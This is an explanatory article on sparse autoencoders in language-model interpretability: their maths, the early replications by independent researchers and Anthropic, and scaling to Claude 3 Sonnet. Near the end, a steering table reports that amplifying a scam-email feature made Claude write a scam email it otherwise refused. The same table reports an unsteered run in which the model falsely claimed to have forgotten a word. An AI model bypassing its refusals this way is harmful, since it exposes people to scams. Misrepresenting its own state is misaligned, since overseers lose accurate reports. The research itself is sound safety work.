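# How sparse autoencoders spread between AI labs: replication, open releases and use

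## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what can be shared or replicated?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. It developed from dictionary learning, an older family of techniques for describing data as combinations of a few items from a large learned set. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba have trained SAEs on their own models, and some of these SAEs are public.

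Sparse autoencoders appeal to researchers partly because they could help make models safe. If researchers could list every feature of a model and explain its computation from that list, they might be able to guarantee that it will not deceive people. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) called this an "ambitious dream" in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The everyday uses are more modest: finding out which concepts a model represents as it reads a text, monitoring particular concepts, and changing them to see what happens.

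### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes lists of numbers for each token as the text passes through its layers. An activation is the list for one token at one point in the network.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and SAE researchers use the description of them that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts read from a running sum called the residual stream and add their output back into it. At any depth, a token's residual stream is its starting list of numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of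 thousands in large ones.

There is little reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean something, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. Inside an MLP, the numbers are the outputs of neurons. It is more reasonable to expect each of these to represent one concept, but most don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

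The usual explanation is superposition, where the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When all the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

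Concepts that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A nonlinear step that cuts small values to zero can filter out this interference if few concepts are present at once. Larger spaces can hold many more concepts with little interference, because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

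It is less certain how far this describes real models. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors thought it "very unclear" what would generalise from their toy models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recovering every combination of nonzero features with a single linear map takes a width nearly quadratic in the number of those features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent work in which meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, which matters here because a standard SAE looks only for single directions.

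Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, but gave up. They argued that training can produce a neuron that responds to several concepts even when nothing forces the concepts to overlap. Suppose four equally common concepts never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only the first concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it produces the neuron that responds to two concepts. The remaining option was to leave the model as it is and separate the directions afterwards.

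### The encoder, the decoder and the first loss

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input. The sparse kind does this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature; the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The list f is normally much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on an MLP layer of 512 neurons, and focused mostly on one with 4,096 features.

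A dictionary that large could copy its input in countless uninformative ways. The first SAEs for language models avoided this with a loss of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a weight the researcher chooses.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary whose features point along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), needs both features, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which sum to 2.8. A dictionary with a feature along (0.6, 0.8) needs only that one, at strength 2. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty is 2.8λ with the first dictionary and 2λ with the second, so training moves towards the single feature, though only if many activations lie along that line. The dictionary has room for a limited number of features,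 and one that helps with a single unusual token barely reduces the total penalty. Training uses no labels, and people interpret the features afterwards.

The same example shows why the directions need a fixed length. If the dictionary could contain (6, 8) in place of (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 0.2 would give the same reconstruction, and the penalty would fall tenfold with no gain in sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both fix every direction at length one for this reason. The example also shows that the L1 penalty makes every feature slightly too weak. With λ at 0.2, an exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.40, while a strength of 1.9 has a loss of 0.39, made up of 0.01 in error and 0.38 in penalty. Later activation functions such as TopK and JumpReLU address this problem.

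Training a sparse autoencoder on a small model takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations from the public Pythia models, and each run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations because they found that more data made the features sharper.

### Measuring what the reconstruction loses

The simplest description of an SAE uses two numbers, L0 and reconstruction error. L0 is the average number of features active per token. In the example above, it would be 2 for the axis dictionary and 1 for the other. Reconstruction error measures how far x̂ is from x. Researchers often divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation to get the fraction of variance unexplained.

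To test whether the missing part mattered to the model, which neither number measures, researchers run the model on a body of text and record how well it predicts each next token. They then run it again with x̂ in place of x and measure how much the prediction loss rises.

In the early papers, replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made its predictions considerably worse. When Cunningham and colleagues did this to the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides, so the replacement raised the loss by 21% as much as deleting the layer's output would. Their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

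The second result is not simply better than the first, because one concerns a residual stream, which carries everything the later layers receive, and the other concerns a single MLP in a one-layer model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) found that residual-stream SAEs consistently added more loss than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although the unexplained variance was about the same.

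Making an SAE sparser also tends to make it less accurate, so a fair comparison needs several settings of λ. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural setting. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

### Reading features and acting on them

One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that best tracked the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

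People cannot inspect thousands of features this way, so they hand the job to a language model. This is automated interpretation, and it goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* of 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored descriptions of the neurons of GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to SAE features:

1. Record the feature's strength on short fragments from 50,000 lines of web text.
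2. Show GPT-4 five of the twenty strongest fragments and ask for a description.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ask it to predict the strengths on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random.
4. Take the correlation between predicted and actual strengths as the score.

A feature described as the letter W and words starting with it scored 0.55. Another, described as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so that description was useless. SAE features scored better on average than neurons or random directions, but the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. There is some reason to doubt the descriptions in any case. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports a stricter test of OpenAI's original neuron descriptions, which checked whether each neuron fires on every text that fits its description and on no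 others. It found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts only a property someone has chosen in advance, such as the number of lines in a piece of code (an example from *LPASS*, 2025). The idea dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Training a probe requires labelled examples, whereas an SAE is trained without labels and may find concepts nobody thought to look for. When the target is already known, a probe is the obvious baseline, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that any claim for SAE-based detection needs a comparison with probes on the original activations.

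Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. In the method of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the researcher runs two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, scales the difference and adds it at a chosen layer. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists many later ways of finding such a direction without an SAE. With an SAE, the direction comes from the decoder. When Bricken and colleagues fixed features at a high value, the model's text changed to match the interpretations of those features. If the researcher replaces the original activation with an edited SAE reconstruction, the effect of the edit mixes with the damage from the reconstruction error. Adding only the change, D(f′ − f), to the original activation avoids this, as Lamsiyah and colleagues describe.

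An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a model but shows little about how the next layer uses them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem with transcoders, which have the same architecture as SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. The influence of an earlier transcoder feature on a later one is then the product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's strength on the current token, and the second is the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, which is the same for every input. In a blind reading of 50 features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features seemed interpretable.

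Some transcoders cover a single layer, while others, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls cross-layer, predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a caution from Chris Olah, who co-wrote the Anthropic papers above, that a transcoder may predict a layer's output accurately but use a different mechanism from the layer's own.

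### What a lab can share

A lab that has trained an SAE can release any of the following, listed roughly from least to most.

1. A paper. Readers learn the method and see the features the lab chose to print.
2. A feature viewer, a web page that shows for each feature the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes likelier. Bricken and colleagues put up viewers for 90 dictionaries and suggested sorting at random, which is some protection against cherry-picking. Visitors still see only the texts that the lab ran.
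3. Training code. Outsiders can train SAEs of their own on any model they can run.
4. The SAE's weights, the numbers in E, D, b and c. These spare outsiders the training, which for large collections is the costly part. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope under an open licence, separate from the custom licence on the Gemma 2 models themselves.
5. The activations, or the text that produced them. With these, others can retrain the SAE and see how much depended on the settings. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations from one point in one layer of a nine-billion-parameter model, and about 20 pebibytes in all, so sharing the text is more practical.
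6. The weights of the model under study. Anyone can then produce activations from any text, measure the added loss and steer.

An SAE's weights are of little use without the model's weights. The encoder needs the model's activations as input, and a commercial chat service returns only text. Steering is also impossible, because it requires adding a direction to those activations. Outsiders can't carry the directions over to another model either. A direction is a list of coordinates, and the coordinates of one model's residual stream have no fixed relation to another's, even if the two models have the same design. Outsiders can still study the geometry of the dictionary, such as which features point in similar directions, but they can't tell what those features are without texts that activate them. Lieberum and colleagues say a weakness of earlier SAE work on proprietary models was that the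 wider community found it hard to build on.

### Three kinds of replication

Rerunning an experiment means using the same model, data and settings to check whether the results match. This catches bugs and lucky runs. Outsiders can rerun the experiments of Cunningham and colleagues, who studied public models and published their code, but they cannot do the same for an SAE on a closed model, however detailed the paper is.

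Applying the method to another model tests whether it works beyond the original one. Bricken and colleagues ran a small test of this by training a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point and in the tokens used for its dictionary. They found an Arabic-script feature there too, and its activity correlated with the original's at 0.91. For multilayer models, they cited work by others. Applying the method to another model is the easiest kind of replication, but a success can mean less than it seems to, because the loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, and training will return a set of features from almost any activations.

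Retesting the claim means looking for ways the conclusion could be wrong, if necessary with a quite different experiment. One worry about the 2023 results was that the features might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues therefore shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. They found many features for single tokens and others they could not interpret, and concluded that training had given the activations real structure. An outside retest would be stronger evidence, because they judged the features themselves.

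Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims about SAEs that papers often conflate. Recovery is the claim that the SAE found the structure that was there, which researchers can verify directly only on artificial data whose structure they know. Readability is the claim that a feature's description predicts its behaviour on new examples, including awkward ones. Faithfulness is the claim that the model itself computes with these features, and testing it requires interventions with careful controls. Usefulness is the claim that the SAE succeeds at some task when compared with a fair alternative. A feature can be useful for steering even if the explanation of what it does inside the model is false.

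### Working practice and research genre

A method has become a working practice at a lab when the lab uses it repeatedly in training, checking or releasing its models. Outsiders can look for three signs of this. The lab may report the same kind of analysis for successive models, or it may have a named team or a standing software pipeline for running the analysis. The most telling sign is that the analysis changes a decision, for instance when the lab removes a batch of training data or holds back a release because of what it learned from a feature.

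A research genre is a body of papers, tools and benchmarks that build on one another without regular practical use. SAEs have clearly produced one, since Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies in language processing alone. The size of the genre is not evidence for or against practical use, because a lab can publish heavily on a method it never uses in production, or use one it has stopped writing about.

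Some cases fall between research and routine use. A single SAE analysis in the documents released with a new model counts as use, but it doesn't show that the lab uses SAEs routinely. An interpretability team that trains SAEs on its employer's best model is still doing research until the people who train or release that model act on the findings. The public record is also skewed, because labs have good reason to announce that a tool helped them find a problem and little reason to mention that they stopped using it.

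## Where did the method begin, and could outsiders reproduce it?

Neuroscientists proposed a version of dictionary learning in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex encodes images, and later researchers applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a network. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues tried it on a 12-layer transformer. According to Bricken and colleagues, that group looked for fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so it could not have found the extra concepts that a network is thought to store in superposition. The SAEs that AI labs later trained descend from a short 2022 report.

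### A test on artificial data

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the start-up Conjecture, wanted to know whether an SAE finds the directions that actually produced its data, or just some set of directions that reconstructs the data using only a few at a time. They could check this only on data whose directions they already knew, so for *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) they made artificial activations. They drew random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and built each activation by adding a few of them at random strengths. They made some directions more common than others and some likely to occur together, as they expected in a real network.

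To score a dictionary, they found the learned feature closest to each true direction, took the cosine of the angle between the two, and averaged these cosines. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matches have cosines of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9. Learned features that match no true direction don't affect the score, so a dictionary with many of them can still score close to 1.

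The SAE recovered nearly all the true directions, which somewhat surprised the authors. It did so over almost a tenfold range of λ, the weight on the L1 penalty, and with dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true set.

The results on a real model were much less clear. The researchers trained a six-layer language model on Wikipedia and looked for indirect signs of success, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed. The patterns differed a good deal from those in the artificial data. In early 2023 they tried again with a much smaller model, which had 64 neurons in each MLP layer, and presented the work as *Minor sparse coding update*. This time the patterns were closer to those in the artificial data, and *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* attributes the earlier mismatch to SAEs that had not trained for long enough. The researchers labelled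 a sample of features and estimated that one layer held about 600 that were easy to name, such as one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They called their count of features in that layer very tentative.

Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith wrote and published their own. They showed their plots beside the originals in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, and mentioned that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the work. These replications repeated the same experiment with new code. They confirmed that the algorithm works on data made to suit it, but did not show whether language models produce data of that kind.

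### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

Cunningham and Smith then worked with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Sharkey on the paper that appeared in September 2023. None of the organisations they listed as affiliations sells a language model. One was EleutherAI, the non-profit behind the Pythia models. It got the project's computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave, and OpenAI donated the credits for running GPT-4.

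They studied Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. They collected activations by running the models on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and used dictionaries from half to eight times the width of the residual stream. For their main comparison, they scored 150 features from each method with the GPT-4 procedure described earlier. SAE features scored higher than random directions and principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions along which data varies most. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions with unusually lopsided or heavy-tailed values, was the best of the alternatives and matched the SAE features by layer 4.

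Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They used prompts such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob".

1. Run the model on a variant of the sentence in which Vanessa replaces Bob, and record the feature strengths at one layer.
2. Run it on the original sentence and change a few features to their recorded strengths.
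3. Measure how close the predictions come to those for the Vanessa sentence.
4. Repeat with more features, and compare with the same edits along PCA directions.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the researchers needed to change fewer SAE features than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to the target predictions. An autoencoder with no sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the sparser SAEs also reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they could not get the predictions as close to the target, however many features the researchers changed.

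Bricken and colleagues published in October. They chose a one-layer transformer, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", and trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile instead of Anthropic's internal data to make the work easier to reproduce. The independent researchers had studied much larger models. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), Huben estimates that Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, compared with 300 million for Pythia-410M. But Anthropic trained its SAEs on at least 160 times as many activations as Cunningham and colleagues used.

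It also scored the features more thoroughly. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. His samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several concepts can seem to respond to only one when a reader sees just its strongest examples. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. This is strong evidence for these features, but it comes from one member of the research team rating only 162 features and neurons.

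Bricken and colleagues automated the scoring with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. When Claude had to predict how strongly a feature would respond to new text, features again scored higher than neurons, but the SAE trained on the scrambled model had a higher median score than the SAE trained on the real model. The scrambled model's SAE had learned many features that respond to a single token wherever it occurs, and those are easy to describe. A high score on this test therefore isn't enough to show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The real model's SAE did do better in Jermyn's ratings and on the test of which tokens a feature makes more likely.

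Larger dictionaries gave narrower features. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third made no obvious sense until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They called this division of one feature into several "feature splitting", and it suggests that there may be no single correct number of features to look for.

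Huben describes the two papers as a form of replication, since both teams were surprised to learn that the other was doing similar work. The teams used different models, code and parts of the network, so each paper counts as an application of the method to another model. But the idea wasn't independent. Sharkey co-wrote the September paper, and Bricken had commented on the 2022 report before it came out. The agreement is good evidence that the method works on more than one small model, but weaker evidence that features are the right way to describe a model, because both teams assumed this from the start.

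### Features that never activate

The main practical obstacle was that many features stopped activating during training. Researchers call these dead features. The ReLU sets a feature's strength to zero whenever its entry in Ex + b is negative. If the entry is negative for every activation in the training data, small changes to the feature's weights leave its strength at zero, so training has no signal for improving the weights and the feature stays dead. The L1 penalty makes this more likely because it pushes all strengths down.

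Dead features waste memory and computing power, and they undermine the purpose of a large dictionary. When Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons on MLP layers, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to score, which left fewer live features than neurons to untangle. The team did nothing about dead features during training, and said its method suited the residual stream best.

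Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by a procedure they called resampling. They ran it four times in the first 100,000 of a million training steps:

1. Find every feature that has not activated in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. For each dead feature, pick one of these activations, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
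4. Point the feature's decoder direction along that activation.
5. Point its encoder direction the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's running averages for the weights that changed.

Resampling restarts dead features on the inputs that the dictionary handles worst. Each revived feature begins with a short encoder vector, so it responds only weakly at first and doesn't disturb the others. The loss still jumped after each resampling, and training broke down if the researchers resampled too often. In the main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 features ended up dead and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of these rare features were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues thought they were a by-product of SAE training.

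### Neel Nanda's replication

An outside replication accompanied Anthropic's paper. Bricken and colleagues had discussed early results with several outside researchers and invited them to comment. One was Neel Nanda, who had co-written the 2021 account of transformers that SAE researchers rely on. He published the long version of his comments as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), together with two trained SAEs, a tutorial and some rough training code.

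Nanda applied the method to another model, a public one-layer transformer called gelu-1l. The model had been trained on 22 billion tokens, four fifths of them web text and the rest Python code. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One layer, 512 neurons | One layer, 2,048 neurons |
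| Activations | Mainly residual stream | MLP | MLP |
| Dictionary size | 0.5 to 8 times the residual stream | 512 to 131,072; mainly 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activations used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Remedy for dead features | None | Resampling from badly reconstructed activations | New random weights |
| Effect of using the reconstruction | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 (Pythia-70M, layer 2) | 79% of the MLP's benefit kept (main dictionary) | 92% of the MLP's benefit kept |

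Nanda reproduced the main results. He set aside the features that almost never activated, looked at the first eight of the rest, and could interpret six, including one for headlines and another for phrases like "and I". He said he had not studied this rigorously. He also confirmed that most features are spread over many neurons. About 4% of features each corresponded to a single neuron and another 4% to a group of two to ten, while the remaining 92% were more diffuse.

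His 92% overstates the SAE's performance because it is measured from a model with the MLP's output set to zero. Replacing the MLP's activations with their average, which requires no interpretation, already gets 25%. Measured from that baseline, the SAE recovers about 89% of what is left. Bricken and colleagues similarly warn that they consider their own figures overestimates.

Nanda's dictionary differed from Anthropic's mainly in its rare features. He found no dead features, but about 60% of his dictionary activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these features seemed to mean nothing. He compared this with Anthropic's main dictionary, where 4% of features were dead and 7% were very rare. The figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's cut-off for a rare feature was a hundred times lower. Still, more than half of his dictionary added little, since the SAE kept 92% of the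 MLP's benefit with the rare features and 91% without them.

Nearly all the rare features had the same encoder direction. A second SAE with a different random start found that direction again, and when Nanda prevented the SAE from using it, the rare features clustered around a new one. A reader of his post suggested that because a useless feature adds to the penalty every time it activates, training pushes it towards the direction that makes it activate least. On this explanation, which Nanda found persuasive, that direction is the same for all useless features. The pattern doesn't always appear, though. When he later trained on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model, he got dead features and few rare ones. In February 2024 three Anthropic researchers followed up on his observation in a note on dying features, writing that most features in very wide SAEs ended up in the rare group, which made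 it hard to build larger dictionaries.

Nanda's account also shows how much an outsider had to work out. Bricken and colleagues included an appendix of training advice, but they had added their improvements at different times and justified them mostly with intuition and anecdote, so it was hard to tell which ones mattered. Nanda thought the resampling scheme was complicated, so he gave inactive features new random weights instead, which may be why he had so many rare features. His first SAEs failed because λ was too high and almost every feature died. Copying λ from another paper doesn't solve this, because the right value depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty.

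Shuffling the data was another difficulty. The authors advised Nanda that a training batch should contain as few tokens as possible from the same text. Anthropic had stored and shuffled 10 billion activations, more than Nanda had room for. He kept activations from 1.5 million short texts at a time, shuffled those, and refilled the store when it was half empty.

Nanda also made a mistake that would be easy to make from the paper's wording. Feature directions must keep a length of one. Bricken and colleagues write that they first reset the length after every step, and that removing the part of each update that points along the direction worked better. Nanda removed that part but didn't reset the length. But a sideways step also lengthens a direction slightly. Moving (1, 0) by (0, 0.1) gives a length of about 1.005, and such errors add up over hundreds of thousands of steps, so an SAE needs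 the reset as well. Nanda noted that the error might have affected his other results.

In the two 2023 papers, Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions in the encoder and the decoder, while Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. Nanda had evidence on this choice. In his SAE, the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, so training had clearly separated them. Separate directions can stop the encoder from mistaking one feature for another. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the second is present, at strength 1. An encoder that uses (1, 0) to detect the first feature wrongly reads 0.6. If it uses (1, −0.75) instead, it reads 0 when only the second feature is present and still reads 1 when only the first is.

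Nanda also questioned training the SAE on MLP activations. His model compresses 2,048 neurons into a residual stream of 512 numbers, so three quarters of the dimensions that the SAE tries to reconstruct can't affect anything later in the model. The proportion is the same in Anthropic's model, which compresses 512 neurons into 128 numbers. He suggested training on the MLP's output instead, which would also make the SAE a quarter of the size.

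### Small teams in 2024

A few months later, Joseph Bloom published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). GPT-2 Small is a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Bloom did the work in MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors and funding from small grants. The work again applied the method to another model, and its main product was a set of SAEs for others to use. Bloom described their reconstruction as fairly good and their features as fairly sparse and interpretable.

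Advice from Anthropic and other researchers had made training faster. Bloom highlighted ghost gradients, which give dead features an artificial training signal, and a gradual increase in the size of the training steps at the start. He later wrote in a note that he would edit the post because his views had changed, so the details are best treated as provisional.

In November 2024, one person completed an entire SAE project on Llama 3.2-3B, a Meta model more than seven times the size of Pythia-410M. This project also applied the method to a new model. It showed that, a year after the first papers, a single person could apply SAEs to a model with a few billion parameters.

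Knowledge also passed from outside researchers to Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2024. By January 2025, Cunningham had co-authored a note on training dictionaries with members of Anthropic's interpretability team, which appeared in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

### Large models and useful tasks

The 2023 experiments left open whether SAEs would work on the models that companies sell. Bricken and colleagues considered what it would take to train an SAE on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, with a dictionary 100 times as large. The encoder and decoder would each have 10 billion weights. Many features would also be so rare that the SAE might need a large part of the model's own training text, and they thought training it could take more compute than training the model had. They were still optimistic, because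 they saw this as an engineering problem of a kind that large labs are good at. Labs took it on in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But outsiders could not run those models themselves or easily afford SAEs of that size, so they could no longer do the kind of checking that Nanda did in 12 hours.

Researchers also hadn't tested whether SAEs were useful in practice. The two 2023 papers and Nanda's replication compared SAE features with neurons, random directions and methods such as PCA, mostly by how easy they were to interpret. None of them used an SAE for a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, and compared its performance with that of a linear probe. The Alice and Bob experiment came closest, but researchers had chosen that task because they already understood it well.

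## How did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scale it?

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind on its open Gemma models. These models were far larger than those used in 2023. The original training method had two weaknesses at this scale: more features stopped activating as dictionaries grew, and the L1 penalty made the remaining features activate too weakly. Anthropic mostly kept the method, while OpenAI and DeepMind replaced parts of it.

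### Anthropic and Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected to find abstract concepts in the middle of the model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

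They kept the ReLU and the L1 penalty, but in the penalty they multiplied each feature's strength by the length of its direction. Lengthening a direction therefore no longer reduced the penalty, so the researchers didn't have to fix the lengths at one.

The researchers used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs and extended to larger ones, to decide how long to train. The compute for an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the features means halving the steps. The researchers tried many combinations and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute. This loss approximately followed a power law, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of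 steps.

The scaling laws predict only the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the L1 penalty. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had no reliable way to measure an SAE's quality directly.

Each SAE averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE's dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one's, but it had only roughly four times as many live features, about 12 million.

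Even the largest SAE was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they compared whether each concept had a feature with how often its word appeared. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest one had, for an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State together identify New York City.

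### What the Claude features did

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. To check such features, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so. The researchers chose these features because they were easy to describe, but in a random sample of 100 features and 100 neurons, the features were also easier to interpret on average.

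These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature activates, but not whether the feature activates whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. Anyone using a feature to detect dangerous content would need to know both.

The researchers then steered the model by fixing features at multiples of the highest strength they had observed in the data.

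| Feature | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times the maximum | Claude described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 times | Claude produced an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | Claude gave the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| Addition | 5 times | Claude answered 3 when the code multiplied 1 by 2 |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Claude wrote a scam email it otherwise refused to write |
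| Inner conflict | 2 times | Claude admitted that it could not forget a word, after claiming in the unsteered run that it had |

The code-error feature has the best supporting evidence. It activated on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so it wasn't just detecting typos. However, most of the steering used strengths well above any in the data. Such steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not how much it contributes at its usual strength.

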